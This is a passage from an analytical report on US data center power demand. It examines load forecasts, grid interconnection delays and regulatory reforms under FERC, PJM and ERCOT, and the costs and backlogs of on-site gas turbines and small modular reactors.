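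Equipment ratings cause a different error. A chip's rated power is the most it is designed to draw. It often draws less, but developers request enough power to run every machine at full load, plus a margin for spare equipment. A forecaster who assumes that connections run at full capacity all year will estimate about twice the electricity use implied by Smith and colleagues' 50% average. The error is smaller for forecasts of peak power, because many machines may be busy at once and the utility has to be ready for them.

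Chris Taylor, who runs the battery storage developer GridStor, doubts 451 Research's forecast even though his company profits from high demand. He said, "I'll take the under on the estimate," but added that even the low end was "still a shockingly large number".

### Forecasts that proved too low

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have so far been too low. The 64.4 GW for 2025 was 11% above the 58 GW that 451 Research had forecast that June. The firm has also raised its 2030 forecast by 56% in ten months, from 117.1 GW in June 2025 to 134.4 GW in October and 183.2 GW in April 2026.

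The higher starting point explains little of the increase. The June forecast implied growth of about 15% a year from 2025 to 2030. Applying that rate to 64.4 GW gives 130 GW in 2030, 13 GW more than the original forecast. The other 53 GW of the increase comes from assuming faster growth. In October, 451 Research still expected growth to slow from about 19% a year between 2026 and 2028 to about 12% a year between 2028 and 2030. By April, it expected an average of 23% a year through 2030.

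BloombergNEF has raised its US forecast even more sharply. James reported that its projection for 2035 was 106 GW in December 2025, 36% above its April projection, and 194 GW in July 2026. The April 2025 projection must have been about 78 GW, so the forecast rose by a factor of 2.5 in 15 months.

Repeated upward revisions don't prove that the latest forecasts are still too low. Forecasters tend to extend recent growth, and those who did so in the mid-2000s expected far more demand than appeared. The best evidence for the higher forecasts is the 64.4 GW figure, because it is an estimate of power already supplied, not of announced projects. It shows that growth was faster than 451 Research expected in 2025, but it is little help in judging whether the pace can last another five years.

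Howden's estimate depends heavily on which 451 Research forecast it uses. Under the same grid assumptions, a constant 5% share and 2% growth, the off-grid need would have been 46 GW with the June 2025 forecast and 63 GW with the October forecast. It is 112 GW with the April 2026 forecast.

Figures for 2026 won't do much to narrow the range. Growth of 24% would bring data centers to about 80 GW this year, and 19% would bring them to about 77 GW. That 3 GW difference is much smaller than the error in 451 Research's forecast for 2025, but the same two rates produce totals 36 GW apart when compounded over five years.

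## Why grid connections take longer than data centers do to build

Whether data centers can take more than 5% of the grid's capacity by 2030 depends largely on how quickly utilities can connect them. Developers can build a data center in 12 to 18 months, according to Marsh's *Powering the data surge*, but the grid upgrades needed to supply it reliably often take five to seven years. Much of that time goes on studies, permits and waiting for equipment.

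### From application to first power

Suppose a developer wants 500 megawatts for a new campus in PJM's region. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, would class the campus as a "large load". FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) applies the term to any new commercial or industrial customer that draws at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connects at more than 69 kilovolts, and doesn't share its connection with a power plant.

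The developer applies to the local utility, which notifies PJM and amends its agreement to use the transmission system. PJM's tariff, the rulebook that FERC oversees, has no clear application process or study procedure for customers this large, so a lot depends on the utility. The paperwork should take weeks, but it stalls when the utility can't tell whether the campus will be built, because many of its other requests are the duplicates and speculative projects that McKinsey described.

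Engineers then add the campus to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload, both in normal operation and after another line fails. They also check whether the grid would stay stable. Data centers often switch to their own batteries when the voltage dips, and if this campus did so, demand on the grid would drop by 500 megawatts almost at once. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central US, can require up to three studies of a large customer in addition to its standard ones. One simulates electrical disturbances in very small time steps. SPP also limits changes in a large customer's demand to 20 megawatts a minute, so this campus would need at least 25 minutes to go from idle to full power.

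These studies can take a year or more. PJM has proposed finishing them in one year (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*), which suggests that they often take longer now. A common cause of delay is another project dropping out. If a factory that was going to pay for a new substation withdraws, engineers have to work out again which upgrades the remaining projects need.

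The studies list the upgrades needed and their cost. Buckeye Power, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's Virginia territory, largely from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At that rate, a 500-megawatt campus would require $600 million of transmission investment. Developers and utilities have no standard timetable for agreeing how to divide such costs, which other customers may end up sharing. A developer may withdraw if the cost is too high, and the engineers then have to revise their studies for everyone else.

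S&P Global estimates that permits for the data center itself typically take one to two years. A new transmission line needs separate approval, often from state regulators, and may cross the land of many owners who can object. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini (2026), 84% of power executives worldwide reported slow or difficult permitting, and 76% were frustrated by long connection studies.

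The campus also needs transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate a faulty circuit. The consulting firm Bain puts equipment lead times at 8 to 24 months. Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026) cites 18 to 36 months, but the investment site was recommending shares in an equipment maker at the time. Developers can save time by ordering before they have their permits, but they risk paying for a transformer they can't use.

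Building the data center takes another 12 to 14 months, according to S&P Global. The utility's construction time depends mostly on distance. A substation beside an existing line is a much smaller job than a new line through several counties.

Once the upgrades are ready, the utility tests them and energizes the connection, which should take weeks or a few months. Until then, the campus may get only part of its power, or a supply the grid operator can interrupt. SPP now offers large customers an interruptible supply while they wait for permanent service, for up to seven years, which is also the long end of Marsh's range.

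### What Howden's 72 months measures

Howden's figure, as Lisay reported it, is the delay added to a data center's normal timeline. In the worst case, the delay is six years, so a data center that would otherwise take 12 to 18 months would take seven to seven and a half years.

Subtracting Marsh's shortest construction time, 12 months, from its longest grid upgrade time, seven years (84 months), also gives 72 months. Howden may have calculated its figure another way, but if it used this subtraction, it compared the slowest grid upgrade with the fastest construction, and few projects will have both.

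The subtraction also assumes that the developer applies for power on the day construction begins. Developers can apply earlier, while still getting permits. S&P Global's estimates for the data center come to 24 to 38 months from the start of permitting. The table shows how much this changes the delay. Its last row uses JLL's average wait for a grid connection in the main data center markets, which is more than four years.

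| Comparison | Data center | Grid | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction only, against Marsh's upgrade times | 12–18 months | 60–84 months | 42–72 months |
| Permits and construction, against Marsh's upgrade times | 24–38 months | 60–84 months | 22–60 months |
| Permits and construction, against JLL's average wait | 24–38 months | More than 48 months | At least 10–24 months |

The last row is probably closest to a typical project in a busy market, although JLL's average may include markets outside the US. It implies that even if a developer applies early, the finished building will sit idle for a year or two.

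### Why utilities build slowly

Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies gave Fortune two explanations. One is that the grid has thousands of parts that must work together, so expanding it takes "deliberate study and planning", which can last years. Electricity spreads across every path open to it, so a new campus in one county can overload a line in the next. A utility could connect the campus sooner by skipping the studies, but it would risk causing blackouts nearby.

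Marsh's other explanation is that utilities fell out of practice while demand was flat. A utility with flat sales has no reason to keep large teams of engineers and line crews or to place big orders for equipment. He also describes a shortage of skilled workers, with the industry competing for the few contractors who know how to build power plants and grid equipment.

The grid's history supports the second explanation. US capacity grew much faster in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the grid also consisted of many interdependent parts. The grid was much smaller and builders faced fewer permitting rules, but the physics was the same. Complexity explains why a connection takes some years, but not why it takes longer than it used to.

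Utilities also have reasons to be cautious. Marsh points out that they must keep serving homes and other businesses, and that they and their regulators are reluctant to do anything that could raise those customers' bills. In Capgemini's survey, 78% of data center company leaders named the time needed to build grid infrastructure as the critical constraint.

### The queue for new power plants

Power plants need grid connections too, and their developers usually apply through a separate process. Engineers check whether the grid can deliver enough power to a data center, and whether the lines around a power plant can carry its output away.

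PJM uses its New Services Queue to study power plants, new privately financed transmission lines, and requests for long-term use of the network. A data center that a utility adds to its existing service appears to stay outside the queue. The queue has moved very slowly. According to FERC, PJM has special rules for requests that date from as early as April 2018 and still had no connection agreement in July 2023.

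After an agreement is signed, someone still has to build the plant. S&P Global estimates that gas plants and onshore wind farms commonly take about six years from planning to completion. A developer who began planning one now would finish it around late 2032, or later if gas turbines are hard to get. Most of the large plants that will supply data centers in 2030 must therefore already be well into development.

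FERC has approved several faster ways to connect new generation to the grid. In a July filing, PJM (2026) listed an expedited track for up to 10 large new plants or expansions a year, and a rule that lets a new plant take over the connection rights of one that is closing. Developers can also add generation at an existing plant's site by using spare room on its connection. Replacing a closed plant could save the most time because the lines are already there, but it adds to total capacity only if the new plant is larger than the old one.

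A new power plant next to a data center may need few new lines, because much of its output travels only a short distance. But because the plant and the data center go through separate connection processes, engineers could study the plant alone and conclude that it needs expensive upgrades to send its power across the region. SPP now has a faster process for plants that serve only a particular large customer and are no more than two substations away from it.

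### Shortages of generation, transmission and transformers

A shortage of generation means that the power plants on the grid can't meet peak demand, wherever the customers are. Building new plants or batteries, keeping old plants open, and persuading customers to use less at peak times can all help. Another transmission line within the region would make little difference when every available plant is already running.

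A shortage of transmission means the plants can produce enough power but the lines can't deliver it to the customer. More generation helps only if developers build it on the customer's side of the bottleneck. Building new lines is the obvious remedy but usually the slowest. Utilities can also move more power along existing routes by fitting wires that carry more current or installing devices that steer power toward less crowded lines. FERC wants grid operators to consider such alternatives when they study large customers.

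A shortage of transformers can delay a data center campus even where power plants and lines have spare capacity. Ending the shortage requires more factory output. Until then, earlier orders and standard designs that manufacturers can build in batches would help. Demand from data centers has grown from less than 2% of the US power-equipment market in 2020, and Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to drive 68% of growth in electricity demand through 2030, according to Energy Connects. Manufacturers who doubt that this growth will last have good reason to hesitate before building a factory.

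A national figure such as Howden's 110 GW can't show the difference between these shortages. For example, two campuses may each lack 500 MW, one because it needs a transformer that will arrive in 18 months and the other because it needs a power plant that nobody has started to build.

### PJM and Texas

PJM and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, both face generation and transmission problems. Planners judge the risk of a generation shortage by the reserve margin, which is the firm capacity a grid has beyond its expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. ICF found that neither grid has spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027, which presumably means that both will have only the reserve they need for safety.

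PJM forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers would account for 30 GW of that growth. It has since lowered its 2030 forecast by 0.875 GW, less than 3% of the growth. Individual utilities' forecasts have changed more. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, told PJM to expect an extra 11 GW by 2040, more than double what it had submitted a year earlier. AES Ohio expects 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

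The numbers in Texas are far larger, but they are requests, not forecasts. In June, ERCOT had 438 GW of large customers waiting to connect, almost 90% of them data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August the estimate was 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), about a third of the capacity of all US power plants. The data centers in the queue would need more than twice as much power as 451 Research expects all US data centers to need in 2030.

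The Texas Tribune article *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) noted that ERCOT's forecasts imply Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years. ERCOT itself called the forecasts wrong and blamed the influx of data centers.

In June, Texas regulators approved a new process for sorting the requests. ERCOT would study projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero, instead of one at a time. This should reduce the need to repeat work when a project withdraws. CenterPoint, the Houston utility, expected about 14 GW of projects in its area to qualify for Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). It also expected demand on its system to grow by 50% by the end of 2029.

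In early August, before the process could show results, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero. Developers who don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). If those data centers account for most of the requests, they average roughly a gigawatt each, twice the size of the campus in the earlier example.

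ERCOT aimed to complete the audit by December. Officials warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The audit may remove many speculative projects from the queue, but it has already delayed real ones by at least four months.

The two regions also differ in who makes the rules. FERC has little authority over ERCOT, because the Texas grid is largely separate from neighboring grids, so state officials can approve a new process and suspend it within two months. PJM needs FERC's approval for changes to its tariff and has to work with regulators in more than a dozen states.

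### Changes to the federal rules

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large customers. States and local utilities had handled most such connections until then. The following month, PJM (2025) warned that a central process would bring its own costs and delays and could interfere with connecting power plants. It also insisted on a role for local utilities and transmission owners, who know the equipment.

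In orders issued on June 18, 2026, FERC gave PJM and the five other regional grid operators it regulates 60 days to justify their existing rules for large customers or propose better ones. The operators had to address how they study connection requests, how they would stop costs from shifting to other customers, and what rules apply to flexible customers and to power plants near data centers. FERC also gave them 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation. The orders did not change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out.

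FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but put grid operators on a "short leash", according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

The major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, three months after the original 60-day deadline. PJM had asked for a delay in its case while it consulted its members, and FERC (2026) listed meetings planned as late as September 16. PJM proposed to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review, although it had warned a year earlier about combining the two. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer information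 about costs.

It is less clear whether PJM may delay connecting a data center because the region lacks power plants. In a November 2025 complaint, PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to let PJM connect large data centers only "when they can be served reliably", with enough generation as well as transmission. The *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer* (2025) from OPSI, the organization of state regulators in the region, quotes that condition. According to Energy Central, FERC did not settle the policy question when it ruled on the complaint, but it made clear that PJM should start a formal process if it wanted more authority.

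PJM then proposed to cut power to large customers who had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The objection is reasonable, since states regulate retail sales, but the decision leaves PJM responsible for a reliable grid without the control over new demand it had asked for.

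### Evidence that the changes work

In November 2026, BloombergNEF compared connection policies in 17 markets worldwide and found most of the policies too new to judge. Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned the study, which favors grid connections over on-site gas plants partly for climate reasons. The table summarizes its findings on speed.

| Policy | How it works | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
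| Minimum maturity | Developers must meet basic criteria before they can join the queue | Little evidence of faster connections |
| Financial commitments | Developers pay fees or deposits, or agree to minimum bills | Stronger; one Ohio utility's pipeline fell by more than half |
| Competition | Authorities rank projects where the grid is short of room | Just emerging, with criteria that differ by country |
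| Group studies | Engineers study many requests together | None yet from Texas |
| Bring your own generation | Developers add new power plants to the grid to offset their demand | Can speed up access |
| Flexible connections | Customers accept limits on their supply | Can speed up access |
| Special zones | Authorities speed up permits near spare grid capacity | Too early for a general result |

The clearest measured effect in the US is in Ohio, where Ohio Power's pipeline of requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced special terms for large customers. The drop shows how many developers were unwilling to commit money, but it doesn't show that the remaining projects will get power sooner. Some of the dropped requests may have moved to other utilities' queues.

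A larger financial commitment probably deters speculation more effectively. SPP's fee and deposits for its extra studies total at most $335,000. FERC expects them to discourage speculation, but based on JLL's figures, a 500-megawatt campus would be worth about $6 billion as real estate alone. Deposits of that size would do little to deter a speculator who hopes to sell a site with a grid connection. An obligation to pay a minimum bill for years is a much stronger deterrent.

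Shorter queues and faster studies also don't speed up most of the physical work. If FERC approved PJM's proposal early in 2027 and the first one-year review began immediately, developers would get their results in 2028. Those whose sites need only a substation could have power by 2030 if the transformers arrive on time, while those who need a long transmission line would probably wait until the early 2030s. Projects already close to signing an agreement may see little change, because FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing arrangements.

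## Gas turbines and small modular reactors for data centers

Developers who can't wait years for a grid connection can build their own power supply. The industry calls this "bring your own power", Arshad wrote, and some states now require it. Lisay reported Howden's finding that slow grid growth is pushing data center operators toward on-site power, which brings new energy risks. TechRadar's headline went further, describing AI companies as "funneling millions" into gas turbines and modular reactors. That phrase badly understates the spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $4.75 billion for one energy developer, Intersect Power, according to *The sprint* (2026), a study by the Dutch bank Rabobank. The figures in this section for costs, orders and delivery dates also come from banks, research firms and manufacturers, not from Howden.

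Gas generators already power some AI data centers, but no small modular reactor (SMR) was in commercial operation in the US when Rabobank published its study in May.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas past blades that turn a generator. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the main types. Heavy-duty turbines, the kind utilities buy, can exceed 250 MW each. Utilities usually run them in a combined cycle, in which the exhaust boils water and the steam drives a second turbine, yielding 50% to 80% more electricity from the same fuel. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground. Industrial turbines are simpler and cheaper to service but start more slowly.

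Piston engines work like car engines but are much larger. An 11 MW engine can be 14 meters long. Fuel cells generate electricity from the gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas, which also produces water and carbon dioxide.

The table combines figures from Pandey and colleagues and from Rabobank. The efficiencies for engines and fuel cells are derived from their fuel use per kilowatt-hour, and those for the smaller turbines from the combined-cycle advantage.

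| Equipment | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Fuel energy converted to electricity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | Over 250 MW | 36–84 months | Over 60% | $2,300–2,500 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | About 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | About 33–40% | $1,500–1,800 |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | 38–43% | $1,700–2,000 |
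| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | About 3 months | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 |

Combined-cycle plants are the most efficient option, but few developers choose them for their first power because the wait is too long. Pandey and colleagues observed that suppliers with capacity for new orders tend to win the contracts, almost regardless of how their machines compare. One power plant for Meta in Ohio uses four models of turbine and engine, which suggests that the builder bought whatever was available.

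Fuel cells are the fastest to install, and they emit almost no air pollution apart from carbon dioxide, so they need less permitting. But their stacks wear out after five or six years, and the largest plants built so far produce only tens of megawatts. Permits can be a serious obstacle for turbines and engines. An air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, and Pandey and colleagues blamed permitting for a delay at one of the gigawatt-scale sites Oracle is developing for OpenAI.

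Some developers have turned to older technology. *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) describes data centers that burn gas in factory-made boilers and use the steam to drive a turbine. These plants usually waste more fuel than a modern gas turbine, but developers don't have to wait for one.

### Fuel supply and spare units

A gas plant needs a pipeline with spare capacity. An engine plant supplying 500 MW around the clock would burn about 100 million cubic feet of gas a day, assuming it uses 8,500 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, the middle of Rabobank's range. At Rabobank's assumed price of $4.00 to $4.50 per million Btu, the fuel would cost $150 million to $170 million a year, or $34 to $38 per megawatt-hour.

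The site also depends on that pipeline at all times, because storing enough gas for even a few days is rarely practical. In February 2021, freezing weather cut gas production in Texas and contributed to long blackouts. A campus with its own turbines would have been exposed to the same shortage. Some developers add diesel generators for this reason. For example, the data center company Nexus sought a permit for 613 MW of gas engines and 152 MW of diesel backup at one site.

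Equipment failure is the other danger. According to Pandey and colleagues, the US grid has averaged 99.93% uptime over the past ten years, which means about six hours a year without power. The grid pools thousands of generators, so customers rarely notice when one fails. A campus that runs only on its own plant needs its own spare generators. Suppliers recommend at least one, and preferably two, so that a failure during maintenance doesn't cut the supply.

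An isolated plant also has to handle sudden changes in demand. Thousands of AI chips start and stop work together during training, and their power use can jump by megawatts in less than a second. The jump is small relative to a large grid, but it can disturb a single plant's frequency enough to trip breakers. Operators therefore add batteries or heavy flywheels to smooth out these changes. Elon Musk's AI company xAI used Tesla batteries at its Memphis site.

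Not every AI data center needs power as reliable as the grid's. Pandey and colleagues argued that training clusters can manage with less because their chips fail often anyway, so xAI and the developer Crusoe could avoid paying for many spare generators. AI companies also routinely save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, so an outage loses them hours of work, not months. Tony Lenoir of 451 Research therefore overstated the problem when he said in S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) that an interrupted training run generally has to start again from the beginning. Data centers that answer customers' requests can tolerate much less interruption.

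### A 500-megawatt campus without the grid

Pandey and colleagues calculated how many generators a 200 MW site would need. Their approach can be scaled up to a campus that draws 500 MW, including cooling, and has no grid connection.

With 11 MW engines, the campus would run 57 at 80% of full power. If one failed, the other 56 would rise to 81%. Keeping the same proportion of spares as in the 200 MW example adds eight more engines. Turbines lose efficiency when they run below full power, so the operator would run 18 turbines of 30 MW each at about 93% and keep five more switched off. Starting one takes five to ten minutes, and batteries would have to supply the missing power until then.

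| Generator | Running | Spare | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 MW engine | 57 | 8 | 715 MW |
| 30 MW aeroderivative turbine | 18 | 5 | 690 MW |
| 250 MW heavy-duty turbine | 2 | 2 | 1,000 MW |

The last row assumes one heavy-duty turbine on standby and another free for maintenance. The campus would have to buy twice the capacity it uses, which cancels much of the benefit of the larger turbines' efficiency. Using very small generators would mean more maintenance. Each engine needs minor servicing about every 2,000 hours, so 57 running engines would need about 250 services a year, and a fleet of 2.5 MW engines would need over 1,000.

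The 65 engines would cost about $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. Developers may accept a smaller margin of spare capacity. Pandey and colleagues attributed only 10% to 17% of extra capacity to spares at Vantage's planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, compared with 43% in the engine example.

At full load all year, the campus would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours, and the yearly cost depends on whose price estimate is right. S&P Global put on-site power at about $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, including spare units and the equipment that manages a private grid. It called that at least twice the typical tariff for a large customer, which implies a tariff of at most $80 to $85. Rabobank estimated $100 to $165 for on-site gas and $90 to $95 for grid power.

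| Source | On-site power, per year | Grid power, per year | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | $700–745 million | At most $350–370 million | At least $350 million |
| Rabobank | $440–720 million | $395–415 million | $20–330 million |

Rabobank assumed cheap gas and few spare generators to reach its low figure, so S&P Global's estimate is better for a campus that has to be as reliable as the grid. S&P Global also found that on-site costs had risen 30% to 50% in two years because equipment and labor had become more expensive.

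Even an extra $350 million a year is small compared with the campus's potential revenue. Pandey and colleagues estimated that AI cloud computing brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a 500 MW campus would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year, so opening a month early would generate more revenue than the year's extra power cost. These figures are revenue, not profit, and assume customers keep paying today's prices for computing. If prices fell sharply, on-site power would be much harder to justify.

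### Turbine backlogs and prices

US orders for gas turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Manufacturers can't keep up with demand. GE Vernova, the largest US maker, ended 2025 with a backlog of 83 GW, about three and a half years of work at the 24 GW a year it has promised to reach. Siemens Energy said it was "booked out" to 2028, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Robb reported that by September, delivery dates for new turbine orders had reached 2032.

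Turbine prices have risen too. Wood Mackenzie expects them to reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, about $400 (195%) more than in 2019. The turbine is only about a quarter of the cost of a combined-cycle plant, but labor and other equipment have also become more expensive.

Manufacturers could build more factories, but past collapses in demand have made them cautious. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, when power companies expected the internet to drive up electricity demand. Then the dot-com bubble burst and orders collapsed. Sales fell again after 2016, and GE and Siemens each had years with production below 10 GW. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues found that both companies were investing in staff and machinery but not enlarging their factories. Their suppliers are even more exposed to a fall in orders. Four Western firms make most of the turbine blades, which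 must withstand extreme heat, and also supply jet engine makers.

Newcomers are taking some of the orders. Patel (2026) reported in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia was returning as the three largest makers expanded production. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea sold 1.9 GW of turbines to xAI. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, has a contract to supply 1.2 GW to Crusoe.

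Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the worst of the shortage is passing. According to Latitude Media's *Is the gas turbine bottleneck solving itself*, they expected the world's annual supply of turbines and close substitutes to grow by more than 80% by 2030, to over 125 GW. S&P Global expected manufacturers' plans to raise turbine production capacity by only about 30%. The Jefferies figure includes engines and other on-site equipment, but it implies growth of more than 60% even without them, so the two forecasts conflict.

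Jefferies makes a stronger case for small equipment than for large. In February 2026, it calculated that customers had booked over 90% of large turbine production for 2028 and 70% for 2029, compared with 65% and 33% for the smaller systems that data centers use on site. A developer could therefore still order engines for 2029 when most large turbines were already booked. On-site projects avoid the wait for a grid connection but need many of the same parts and workers, and Jefferies warned that shortages of transformers, switchgear and skilled labor could still delay them.

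### Announced plants and working plants

Developers have announced far more on-site power than they have built. Rabobank counted more than 130 GW of planned generation at US data centers in May, over 80% of it gas. S&P Global put the pipeline at 180 GW a month later. Heavy-duty turbines and combined-cycle plants made up 41 GW of Rabobank's total, and developers who have not secured turbines are unlikely to finish those plants by 2030. Developers did not disclose the turbine type for about another 20 GW.

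The amount in operation is much smaller. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues wrote that every major AI cluster in the US except xAI's ran on grid power. By then xAI had deployed over 500 MW of turbines near its data centers. Many were truck-mounted units that it rented to avoid waiting for new ones. Crusoe also planned to install ten turbines, totaling 360 MW, at its campus in Abilene, Texas. They can serve as backup once the grid supplies the site.

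Three other projects show how much the plans vary in size and progress.

| Project | Owner and customer | Size | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates, Ohio | Williams, for Meta | 400 MW from two plants | About $1.6 billion when Williams announced it | Under construction in late 2025; listed by Rabobank as supplying Meta in May 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | VoltaGrid, for Vantage | 2.3 GW | About $4–4.6 billion at typical engine prices | Equipment on order in late 2025 |
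| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 9.2 GW | $33 billion | Announced February 2026 |

The Portsmouth project is the most expensive per unit of power, with a budget of $3.6 billion per gigawatt. That is about 50% more than Rabobank's price for a combined-cycle plant, although the budget may cover more than the generators. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the project could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines. Their combined capacity would be more than a third of the turbine capacity GE Vernova hopes to produce in a year.

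Some projects counted as on-site power depend on a utility. Rabobank counted as on-site 2.5 GW of gas plants that the utility Entergy is developing for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, but Pandey and colleagues described the campus as served mainly by Entergy's grid. Counting such plants as on-site makes the on-site pipeline look larger, though the plants don't reduce what data centers need from utilities.

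### Emissions and temporary plants

BloombergNEF estimated that the on-site gas plants announced for US data centers would increase emissions by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total if developers built and ran them all. It put the plants' annual emissions at 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The two figures seem inconsistent, because 345 million tonnes is about a quarter of power sector emissions, not a tenth. Carter, King and colleagues (2026) put those emissions at 1,389 million tonnes in 2024 in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group. Most likely, 345 million tonnes is everything the plants would emit, while the 10% is what they would add compared with taking the same electricity from the grid. On-site gas generators emit roughly half a tonne per megawatt-hour, and the US grid averages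 about a third of a tonne. The plants would therefore add about 115 million tonnes, or 8% of the 2024 total, which is close to BloombergNEF's 10%.

The grid might not be so much cleaner than on-site gas in practice. Carter and colleagues modeled faster growth in data center demand and found that utilities could add little extra capacity by 2030, partly because turbines are scarce. In their model, existing gas and coal plants ran more and met 55% to 85% of the additional demand. A data center that joins the grid in 2029 may therefore cause more emissions than the grid average suggests. Any resulting advantage for on-site gas should shrink in the 2030s as developers add more solar and wind.

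BloombergNEF was also concerned that stopgap plants would become permanent, because it may be cheaper to keep running them long after grid power is available. The cost figures support this, since a company that has already paid for its generators only has to compare the grid tariff with the cost of continuing to run them. Fuel costs $34 to $38 per megawatt-hour, and even with maintenance added, the total could easily be below an $80 tariff. The company would then keep its own plant running, even though building it was the more expensive choice.

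S&P Global expects most data centers to move to the grid eventually because it is more reliable and cheaper. Jefferies expects the same, but thinks on-site plants could run for up to ten years first. It calculated that an engine at 80% use can run for more than 11 years before its first major overhaul, but that assumes an overhaul at 80,000 hours, the top of its range. At 40,000 hours, the bottom of the range, the overhaul comes after less than six years, and its cost would give a company a good reason to switch to the grid. A company that keeps its engines only as backup would burn very little gas.

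BloombergNEF's total is an upper limit. If developers build a fifth of the announced plants, emissions will be roughly a fifth of that total.

### How small modular reactors work and get approval

An SMR makes electricity the way a large reactor does, by splitting uranium atoms and using the heat to drive a turbine. It produces up to about 300 MW, less than a third of a typical large reactor's output, and companies plan to make much of it in factories, in sections that crews assemble on site. Its smaller core also gives off less heat after a shutdown, so many designs can cool themselves without powered pumps.

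Building the same small reactor many times in a factory should lower its cost. The first few will not benefit from this, and they also lack a large plant's economies of scale, because a small reactor still needs operators, guards and a license. Technology companies are attractive customers for these expensive early units because they want constant, carbon-free power and can afford to pay extra for it.

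The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers two main routes to approval for a new reactor. Under the older one, a developer first applies for a construction permit, and the NRC reviews the site, the environmental effects and a preliminary design. The developer then builds the reactor and applies for an operating license, which requires the final design. The newer route combines both approvals in one license. The developer has to finish more of the design before construction starts, and the NRC checks the completed plant before allowing it to load fuel. A developer can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design in advance, so that later projects don't have to repeat that part of the review.

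In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. *The Nuclear Industry at a Turning Point* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers the reforms that followed and the risks of construction. Construction may be a harder problem than licensing. Faster reviews can save a year or two, but crews still have to build a kind of plant that no one in the US has run commercially. Several designs also need uranium enriched well beyond the level in ordinary reactor fuel, and few suppliers can make it.

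TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, is among the SMR developers furthest ahead. It has a construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming called Natrium, which uses liquid sodium as a coolant and stores heat in tanks of molten salt. At 345 MW, the reactor is slightly larger than the usual definition of an SMR. TerraPower still needs an operating license. Rabobank expects the plant to start no sooner than the early 2030s and estimates that less than 2 GW of SMR capacity in total is likely to be running in the US before 2033.

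### Nuclear deals and reactor restarts

S&P Global reported that technology companies have announced 30 GW of nuclear deals in two years. In some deals, the companies pay to develop new reactors, and in others they promise to buy electricity from existing reactors or ones due to reopen. The table gives the terms of the main deals as the companies announced them between 2024 and January 2026.

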